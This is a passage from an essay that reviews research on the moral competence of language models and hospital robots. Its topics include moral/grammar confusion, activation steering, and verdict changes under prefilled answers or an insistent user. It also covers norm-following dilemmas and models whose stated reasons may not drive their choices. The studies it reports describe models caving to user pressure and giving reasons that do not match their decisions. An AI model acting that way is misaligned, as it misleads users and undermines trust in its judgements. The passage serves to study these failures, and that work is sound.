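Many models didn't separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is about ten times the size of the 7B model. For grammar, Qwen2.5-7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages.

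For another test, Cho and colleagues put an irrelevant object into each sentence, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on the wrist of a nurse who is present at the kidney donation. They asked the models for economic value and compared the answers with the retail prices. The table gives correlations for some of the models:

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Economic ratings with people's moral ratings | Economic ratings with price |
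|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

The closed models, whose makers don't publish their inner workings, didn't show the confusion on grammar, and neither did Qwen3 32B. Small closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano did show it on economic value, but Cho and colleagues report none in the large closed models. Gemma 3 27B did fairly well on economic value despite doing badly on grammar. Size alone didn't predict the confusion, which tended to be shared by models in the same family.

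The economic results are harder to interpret than the grammatical ones. The models had to rate the economic value of a sentence that described both a watch and a kidney donation. A model that gave the donation a high value may have taken the question to be about the act. People might have done the same, but the researchers compared the models' ratings with shop prices, not with people's answers to that question.

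The comparison is fair for grammar. When the researchers chose sentences to which Qwen2.5-7B assigned about the same probability at each level of grammar, its moral and grammatical ratings still correlated at 0.40. This control addresses the objection that a model might give low ratings to any improbable sentence, since sentences about atrocities and sentences full of mistakes are both unusual.

Moral content distorted the models' ratings of grammar, but bad grammar hardly affected their moral ratings. The moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 or more for every model in the main text's results table. If manners worked like grammar, a robot using such a model might rate a thief's polite "good morning" as rude, but it wouldn't rate a surgeon's failure to say it as immoral.

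That assumption is doubtful. Grammar is a convention, since English speakers could have used other rules, but it isn't a social norm of the kind a hospital robot needs. Grammatical mistakes don't make anyone lose a turn, and managers can't suspend a grammar rule for an afternoon. Testing the assumption would require repeating the experiment with greetings and queues, varying how well a person observes the convention and how kindly they behave in other ways.

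### Removing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues also computed directions inside the models, but they built the moral direction by subtracting representations of bad deeds from those of good deeds, and the grammatical direction by subtracting representations of faulty sentences from those of correct ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, sentences' scores on the two directions correlated at up to 0.75.

They then tried to repair the ratings by interfering with the moral direction. To remove a direction v from the activations h, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it. When this didn't work reliably, the researchers subtracted it twice, which turns the moral part round:

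h′ = h − 2(v · h)v

With this change in its middle layers, Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings came closer to people's, and the correlation of its economic ratings with price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its ratings of unrelated things, such as the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change. So moral content had been interfering with the grammar and economic ratings. But the change also damaged the model's moral judgement, whose correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. A hospital therefore couldn't leave it switched on in a robot that might need to make moral judgements, for example when it meets a patient on crutches.

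Qwen2.5-7B had the widest average separation in Yu and colleagues' study and some of the worst confusion in Cho and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Subtracting breaches of convention from moral wrongs cancels what they share, including their badness, and keeps what differs, such as their subject, whereas subtracting bad deeds from good ones keeps the badness. A model can therefore represent cruelty and incorrectness as different topics and still use much the same sense of "bad" to rate them. The ratings matter more for a robot because it has to act on them.

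Both groups found their pattern in models without instruction training, so the pattern seems to come largely from ordinary text. Cho and colleagues suspect that people's loose use of words like "good" is partly responsible.

### Verdicts under pressure

Researchers have tested models' moral verdicts under different kinds of pressure, some of which look similar to Turiel's questions about authority and location.

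Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, as a robot with a camera might. The models came from open families such as Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma. Each model saw a photograph with a short text and answered whether the behaviour was morally wrong. The researchers then tried to change its verdict in five ways and counted how often they succeeded:

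| Pressure | Personal topics | Interpersonal topics | Societal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented background that reverses the verdict | 40.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| The opposite answer, already begun in the model's name | 63.0% | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| A user who keeps insisting that the answer is wrong | 59.7% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| The invented background, written on the picture | 22.8% | 24.7% | 26.5% |
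| A tick or a cross in the corner of the picture | 11.6% | 12.9% | 13.0% |

These figures are a problem for a robot that relies on such a model to decide what to do. More than one verdict in ten changed because of a tick or a cross in a corner. Models differed widely: when a user was insistent, Gemma 3 27B changed its verdict about 90% of the time, and one of the larger InternVL models only about 14%. The best of three simple remedies, asking the models to review their answers, restored 38% of the lost verdicts.

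Liu and colleagues conclude that societal judgements are the least stable because they depend on abstract ideas such as justice. But the three columns never differ by more than about four points. Individual topics differ much more. Averaged over all the models, the invented background changed 30% of verdicts about harm, compared with 51% about respect and 53% about reciprocity. Harm was also the most stable topic when a user insisted and when the researchers began the answer for the model. This roughly fits Turiel's interviews, though verdicts about harm may be firmer only because the harms were more serious.

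The three domains in the collection of pictures don't correspond to Turiel's distinction between morality and convention, although his theory inspired the collection. All three contain topics that its makers regard as moral. Without breaches of convention for comparison, nobody can tell whether these models change their moral verdicts less readily than their verdicts about conventions.

The invented background resembles Turiel's question about other schools and countries. The researchers asked another model to describe a time, place or culture in which the verdict would be the opposite. They counted every change of verdict as a failure, reasoning that the background leaves the moral situation unchanged. But some backgrounds surely do change it. If a picture shows a man cutting somebody with a knife and the new background sets the scene in an operating theatre, the model should change its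 verdict.

The insistent user is much less like an authority. Up to five times, the user tells the model that its answer is incorrect and orders it to give the other one. In Turiel's interviews, nobody tells the child that her answer is wrong. If someone did, she might well change it to please the interviewer, and a model that gives in may be doing something similar.

### Orders that conflict with avoiding harm

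*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of authority, because its instructions tell the model which moral rules to put first. The researchers adapted the morality chains that Rosen and colleagues had used for simulated trolleys. They wrote 90 dilemmas about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and violence between people, and gave them to ten language models from several companies. Each model chose an action for each dilemma, once without guidance and once with a ranked list of norms that it had to follow strictly.

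In one dilemma, pushing a large person off a footbridge would stop a trolley and save five people. Without guidance, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm above reducing total harm. A model following a list that ranks total harm first should push. All ten models changed their behaviour to some extent when given such lists, but several didn't reliably follow every ranking, such as one that put humans before animals and animals before robots. On a scale where 1 means perfect obedience to the list, the best model averaged 0.924 and the worst 0.841. The models were better at following flat prohibitions, such as not killing, than at working out which option would harm the fewest.

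An instruction can therefore change when a model will choose to harm someone directly, but this is weak evidence against authority independence because every choice in these dilemmas harms somebody. A model that follows the list and pushes may be applying a different view of how to weigh five deaths against one, as many people do. The list doesn't permit pushing a stranger for no reason. The test also records what the model chooses under instruction, whereas Turiel asked children what would be right.

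Singh and colleagues want models that users can control, so they give a model a high score if it changes its action when told to, whereas Liu and colleagues want models that stand firm and give a high score to one that never changes its verdict. A hospital needs a robot that follows the manager's instructions about the queue but refuses if she tells it to shove someone. *CORDA* can't identify such a robot any better than the study of pictures can, because all of its dilemmas concern harm.

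### What a direct test would need

There seems to be no published study that puts Turiel's questions about authority and other places to models released in 2025 or 2026, using both moral wrongs and breaches of convention. It would not be difficult to run one. The tester would ask whether each act is all right, then ask again with permission from someone in charge, and compare the changes:

separation = (C₁ − C₀) − (M₁ − M₀)

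C₀ and C₁ are the percentages of conventional breaches that the model accepts without and with permission, and M₀ and M₁ are the same for moral wrongs. Three imaginary models show why the test needs both kinds of act:

| Imaginary model | Breaches of convention accepted | Moral wrongs accepted | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 10%, then 90% | 10%, then 90% | 0 |
| Never budges | 10%, then 10% | 10%, then 10% | 0 |
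| Distinguishes the two | 10%, then 90% | 10%, then 20% | 70 points |

A test should use moral and conventional acts that are about equally serious. The acts should also be unfamiliar, because a model trained on the internet has very probably read about the swing and the pyjamas and may repeat the textbook answer. Nonsense words like those Smetana used with three-year-olds should avoid this problem, provided the tester invents new ones.

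The permission should be part of the story, so that the model isn't just agreeing with the person it is talking to. It should also come from different people, such as a manager and the patient concerned, because they can permit different things. Similar questions about another hospital or country would test generalisability. The tester should also ask people from several backgrounds all of these questions in the same words. People often let authority excuse spanking or rough military training, so their answers are needed to decide what score a model ought to get.

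A model that answered every question well might still control a robot badly, so the tester would still have to try the robot in a corridor. Someone would introduce herself as the manager, tell the robot to go to the front of the queue, and then tell it to push past a man on crutches. A padded dummy could stand in for the man.

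## Is a robot that has learned to conform morally competent?

If the hospital robot passes the test in the corridor by refusing to push the padded dummy, we still don't know why it refused. It may have worked out that pushing would hurt someone, or it may only have found a strong prohibition on pushing in its records. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters in a machine, and researchers have only recently begun to test for it.

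### Four parts of moral competence

Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz described what such a robot would need in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014). They began with the abilities that make people morally competent and treated each one as a candidate for a robot. They grouped these abilities into four components, and a robot that has learned to conform has part of each:

| Component | What a conforming robot has | What it usually lacks |
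|---|---|---|
| Norms, and the language to discuss them | Records of what people require and forbid | The idea that an act could be wrong even if nobody objected |
| Moral cognition and affect | The ability to notice that an act breaks a norm | Judgements of blame, and any feeling about the act |
| Moral decisions and action | Plans that avoid forbidden acts | A way to settle conflicts that nobody has ranked for it |
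| Moral communication | Refusals, apologies and reports of its evidence | The reason that makes the act wrong |

Judging blame requires more than knowing which norm was broken. If two porters each knock a patient's arm, one because he tripped and the other because he was angry, both have broken the same norm. People blame the angry porter far more because they consider what each man meant to do and what he could have prevented. A norm record like the one Malle and colleagues proposed does not represent intentions, so it gives the robot no way to distinguish the two cases.

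The list helps designers because they can build and test each ability separately, but it doesn't settle whether a robot must also have the right reasons. In principle, a robot could look up the correct refusal, apology and explanation for every situation its designers had thought of.

### Taking someone's word for it

The philosopher Alison Hills discusses a human version of this problem in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has come to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is reliable, so Eleanor believes her. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

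Hills lists six things that a person who understands why an act is wrong can generally do. In the case of the patient on crutches, she can:

1. follow somebody else's explanation of why pushing him is wrong
2. explain it in her own words
3. conclude that pushing him is wrong from the fact that he could fall
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar fact, for example that a dizzy visitor is leaning on a trolley she wants to move
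5. identify the risk of a fall as the reason, given only that pushing him is wrong
6. identify the right reason in the similar case too

A robot that can cite only the people who told it not to push shows none of these abilities. Olson and Forbus's program does better, since it can derive its verdict from the harm and give the harm as its reason. A robot with a language model can produce text that seems to show all six, but it is hard to tell whether the text is connected to what the robot does.

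Hills thinks understanding matters partly because an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If Eleanor gives up meat on her friend's word, she does the right thing, but the suffering of animals plays no direct part in her decision. Olson's argument from luck was that a robot taught only by people doesn't know that harm is wrong, but Hills's argument would apply even if the robot did know.

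Conventions are different because they depend on what people do. If Eleanor asks her friend which fork to use, nobody thinks she should have worked it out for herself, since her friend has seen which one people use. Similarly, a robot can learn where the queue forms entirely from what people tell it and lose very little. If Hills is right, a robot that learns about harm this way misses something, even if it gets every answer right.

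### The spirit of a norm

A robot can also follow a norm to the letter and miss its point. In *Understanding the Spirit of a Norm* (2023), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argue that earlier approaches to machine ethics neglected this problem. They think a robot can't learn the spirit of a norm from data or rewards alone and also needs to make common-sense inferences about its situation.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned never to read out a patient's diagnosis. It rolls into a crowded waiting room and announces that it has a parcel from the HIV clinic for Mr Hughes. It hasn't mentioned a diagnosis, but everyone in the room can guess one. A thousand more examples of robots not reading out diagnoses might not prevent this, but a robot that had learned that the norm protects patients' privacy could recognise the problem at once.

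Conventions have a spirit too, as in the cases of the boy with the crushed cookies and Confucius's silk cap. A robot can take people's word for what a convention is, but it still needs some idea of the convention's purpose to know when an exception is reasonable.

Language models have had trouble with such exceptions. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the MINT Lab at the Australian National University, reports that models tested in 2022 relied heavily on literal rules and particular words when judging cases of permissible rule-breaking. A year later, a system that combined GPT-4 with ideas from moral psychology scored about 84 out of 100 on the same cases, 20 points above the previous best. The improvement suggests that designers can teach a system something about the purposes of rules, though the test used written cases rather than real settings such as a waiting room.

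### What a robot owes the patient

The patient on crutches might not care why the robot stops, as long as it does. A nurse who washes her hands only because an auditor is watching protects him from infection just as well as a nurse who is worried about him. We may admire the first nurse less, but nobody needs to admire the robot. On this view, the robot has to behave reliably toward people, and Hills's point about moral worth doesn't matter.

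People also learn much of their morality from others. A new nurse defers to her hospital's ethics committee on questions she has never considered, and this seems sensible. Paulina Sliwa argues that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral advice, which people often seek because they want to do the right thing (*In Defense of Moral Testimony*, 2012). If a person can be decent while relying on a friend's moral advice, it seems unfair to demand more of a robot.

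This is a good reply to the complaint about moral worth. It is less convincing about reliability, because the nurse who washes her hands for the auditor may not wash them at night, when there is no auditor. Someone who washes them to prevent infection will probably also do so at night, and will think to clean her stethoscope too. A robot's reasons are evidence of what it will do in situations nobody has tested, so they matter even to a patient who cares only about its conduct.

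A designer can sometimes avoid this question by limiting what the robot can physically do. A light robot that moves slowly and stops when it touches anything can't do much harm by pushing, whatever it understands. But these limits can't stop a robot from revealing someone's private medical information by announcing a parcel from the HIV clinic.

### Psychopaths and the swing

Passing Turiel's moral/conventional task might seem to show that someone cares about other people. Psychologists have tested this idea on psychopaths, who typically feel little guilt or empathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have used this kind of research to argue about whether psychopaths are morally responsible for what they do.

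James Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals for *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). He thought that seeing another person's distress normally inhibits aggression, and that this response teaches children to treat harm differently from breaches of convention. He therefore expected psychopaths, who lack the response, to treat moral wrongs like breaches of convention and say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it.

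The psychopaths did fail to distinguish the two kinds of wrong, but in the opposite way. They judged that breaking a convention, like committing a moral wrong, would still be wrong without a rule against it. They were also less likely than the other inmates to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules, since inmates have an interest in seeming reformed. An inmate who calls every act wrong in all circumstances would get the same score as the imaginary language model that never changes its verdict.

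Eyal Aharoni, who later led the study of GPT-4's moral explanations, tried to remove this incentive with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl. For *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), they tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group from outside prison. They told participants in advance how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so calling every act a moral wrong would no longer make anyone look good. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

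The later study is more convincing because it is much larger and addresses faking. But its new method also changed what was tested. Participants who know that a fixed number of the acts count as moral wrongs can sort them by considering what most people would say. This shows that they know which acts other people consider morally wrong, but someone can know that without caring about it.

In both studies, therefore, the task looks like poor evidence of moral concern. Psychopaths are known for their lack of concern, yet Blair's psychopaths gave the moral answers about hitting, and Aharoni's high scorers on psychopathy sorted the acts about as well as the low scorers. Language models may have a similar incentive, since their makers train them to give answers that people approve of. Passing Turiel's task would show that a model can draw the distinction, which is useful in a hospital, but not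 that it would act on it.

A lack of concern for others is less dangerous in a delivery robot than in a psychopath, who may know that hitting is wrong and still hit someone for money or out of anger. The robot has neither motive, but its lack of concern becomes more dangerous if somebody gives it a goal that it can reach faster by pushing people aside.

### Does competence need feeling?

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel anything. She thinks you have to have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, a value can only be an item on a list, with a number for its importance, to a system without feelings. She concludes that such a system doesn't value anything and so can't act for moral reasons. The norm records used in this field closely match the list she describes.

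Mark Coeckelbergh had considered the same problem in *Moral Appearances* (2010). He accepted that robots lack emotions and that a robot that merely followed rules would be "psychopathic" and could be dangerous. But he pointed out that people can't inspect each other's feelings. We trust a nurse because of how she looks, speaks and responds, and human morality depends on such appearances. He concluded that a robot that learned to appear to have emotions could take part in moral life to some extent, without being fully moral.

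Appearances seem a weak basis for trust, given that some psychopaths are charming. A patient may also tell a robot more than he should if it seems to sympathise with him. Coeckelbergh is right that we have no direct access to other people's feelings, but we have good grounds for assuming that a nurse has them because, unlike a robot, she has a body like ours and has been ill herself.

Véliz's argument also has a difficulty, because people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that inflicting it is wrong. She could reply that they know fear and grief, and can work out from these what pain must be like. That seems plausible, but it also suggests that understanding a harm doesn't require experience of that particular harm, which makes it less clear how much experience is necessary.

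The dispute is partly about whether a judgement of competence should settle who is accountable or what the robot can do. Véliz is mainly concerned with whether an algorithm can be autonomous and accountable, and her argument is a strong reason to hold the hospital and the manufacturer responsible when their robot hurts someone. It is a weaker reason to think the robot can't recognise harm, weigh it and act accordingly, because researchers can test for these abilities without first settling whether the robot feels anything.

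### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A robot that has learned to conform has moral performance almost by definition, at least in familiar situations.

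Haas and colleagues think moral competence is hard to establish. A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and a model used worldwide has users in communities that disagree. The researchers call for tests designed to expose imitation and tests designed to find positive signs of competence.

According to an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they also argue that proof of competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". The article gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. Nobody can test such a model on every patient in advance, so its reasons matter for the same practical purpose as the nurse's.

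Few researchers have looked for those reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models:

| What the researchers did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdicts | 33 |
| Tested whether it could weigh the morally relevant features | 23 |
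| Tested whether it noticed that it needed more information | 3 |
| Gave it raw information to sort through | 1 |
| Tested whether its justifications were the real basis of its verdicts | 0 |

In the one study with raw information, programs played text adventure games. MINT Lab's overview reports that adding a language model's moral judgements reduced a program's immoral actions by 39% without making it worse at the games. This is encouraging for robot designers because it shows that a model's moral knowledge can influence what a program does as well as what it writes.

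Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most moral questions have a single correct answer against which to check a model. They would rather ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. For example, reasonable people can disagree about whether a porter with a mild headache may go first, but they would agree that the robot may not knock him over to deliver medication upstairs.

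### Finding what matters

A typical test case might describe a robot that is late and could save time by pushing past a man on crutches. Its writer has already picked out the morally relevant details and left out the noise, the posters and the 30 other people in the corridor. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) examined how much this selection helps language models.

The first experiment used 12 moral dilemmas from published collections. Six language models and 22 ordinary people identified the morally relevant features of each case, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and listed what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers, without seeing a reference answer, and chose the better one on each point. The second experiment, with 586 judges, used 12 unpublished stories that contained irrelevant details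 and avoided morally loaded words. It also included answers from professional philosophers.

The researchers report each model's results as a number β, where zero means that it did as well as the ordinary people. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to theirs is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

For the question about identifying morally relevant features, the reported values correspond to these percentages:

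| Model | Published dilemmas | New stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any question about the published dilemmas. With the new stories, three models did worse at identifying what mattered, and two of those also did worse at weighing it. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

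Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, though even the weakest model won about two comparisons in five. The human answers were also better than average, because the researchers had chosen the best of several for each story. The models couldn't have seen the new stories in training, but these stories also contained more irrelevant detail than the old ones, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal. Oddly, the philosophers did no better than anyone else. Either moral philosophy doesn't help with such stories, or the judges couldn't recognise a better answer.

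The same group is more optimistic about newer models in a later study. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 1,000 short moral cases, then repeated the cases with distractions such as irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat. A model that tracks what matters morally should list much the same features each time.

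To compare the lists, the researchers converted each feature into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how closely the numbers matched. For every feature in one list, they took the best match in the other, then averaged the results. Identical features would score 1. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while answers to the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much smaller and older model often scored no better than it would have for unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect failure.

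The researchers accept that stable answers are necessary but not sufficient for competence, because a model that always gave the same vague list would score perfectly. An average can also hide the one omission that matters. If a robot listed four features of the corridor, and distraction made it overlook only the crutches, three perfect matches and one of about 0.6 would still average 0.9. That would beat all eight models' scores, even though the robot had missed the reason not to push.

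### Ranking wrongs

Another way to test whether a model weighs moral considerations is to check whether its choices are transitive. If it rates shoving a patient as worse than exposing his diagnosis, and exposing his diagnosis as worse than ignoring his greeting, it should also rate shoving him as worse than ignoring his greeting. If its choices form a cycle instead, no ranking of the wrongs could have produced them.

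Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models to choose the worse of two wrongs. The wrongs violated seven principles, including physical care, loyalty and fairness, which gives 21 possible pairs. The researchers used six sets of wrongs of different severity and presented every pair in both orders, so they had 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model, and compared the probabilities with three standards:

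| Standard | Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The model favours the worse wrong in a single ranking at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| Strict | It does so at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixed | It could be drawing on several rankings, each of them transitive | 13 of 60 |

The mixed standard allows for a model that represents people who disagree. It requires, among other things, that for any three wrongs x, y and z

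P(x worse than y) + P(y worse than z) − P(x worse than z) ≤ 1

If a model always rates x worse than y and y worse than z, every ranking it draws on must place x as worse than z. The model therefore can't rate x worse than z only half the time, and the formula rules this out because 1 + 1 − 0.5 is more than 1.

The models produced a ranking 36 times out of 60, far more often than chance would, though Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures. There are 2²¹ ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking, so a model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce one about once in 416 attempts. The models were clearly responding to something in the wrongs, which may have been severity, since violations of physical care were more serious than violations of loyalty in every set.

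The effect of word order is more worrying. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one set, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and as the second least bad in the other. A robot with this weakness might choose to bump a patient or to block a doorway depending on which option its software listed first.

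When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, the inconsistency was hidden. Four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as people have. A hospital that saw only the averages would think its robot had stable priorities. However, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and they might be more consistent if they could reason. People's moral judgements also change with the order of the questions, so it is unreasonable to expect perfect consistency from a robot.

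### Moral ventriloquism

When researchers ask a model for its reasons, it may only repeat the sort of thing that thoughtful people say. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the story of Heinz, whose wife will die unless he steals a drug. They worded the request in three ways and collected more than 600 answers.

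Other language models then classified each answer into one of the six stages of Kohlberg's theory of moral development. At the lowest stages people reason about punishment and their own interests, at stage 4 about law and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 about rights and universal principles. Of the tested models' answers, 86% were at stage 5 or 6. The figure for people is about 20%, and half of people reason at stage 4. Each tested model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, and even the smallest mostly used the language of universal principles.

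Kasat and colleagues infer, plausibly, that training has taught the models to sound morally mature, but their results don't establish this, as they partly acknowledge. Companies train models to produce the kind of answer that Kohlberg ranked highest, and the models that did the scoring had similar training. But a model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy might also talk about rights because it found the arguments for them good. We would also expect a principled person to appeal to principles in every dilemma, so the models' consistency isn't suspicious in itself.

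The study's most relevant finding is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers placed at a lower stage. This could mean that the reasons didn't produce the choices. But Kohlberg's stages classify how people reason, not what they decide. He thought someone at any stage might conclude that Heinz should steal the drug, or that he shouldn't, so it is doubtful that a choice has a stage.

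Research that MINT Lab summarises gives better evidence of a gap. In a study of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem, models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering and more to consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. Their reasons depended partly on when they were asked for them. An earlier study found that what GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 said about abstract values explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

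A hospital could test whether its robot acts on the reasons it gives by changing the facts that the robot cites. If the robot says it won't push a padded dummy because a person could fall, a tester could replace the dummy with a hanging curtain. A robot that acts on this reason should now push through. The tester could then seat a volunteer behind the curtain with his feet showing underneath, and see whether the robot stops.
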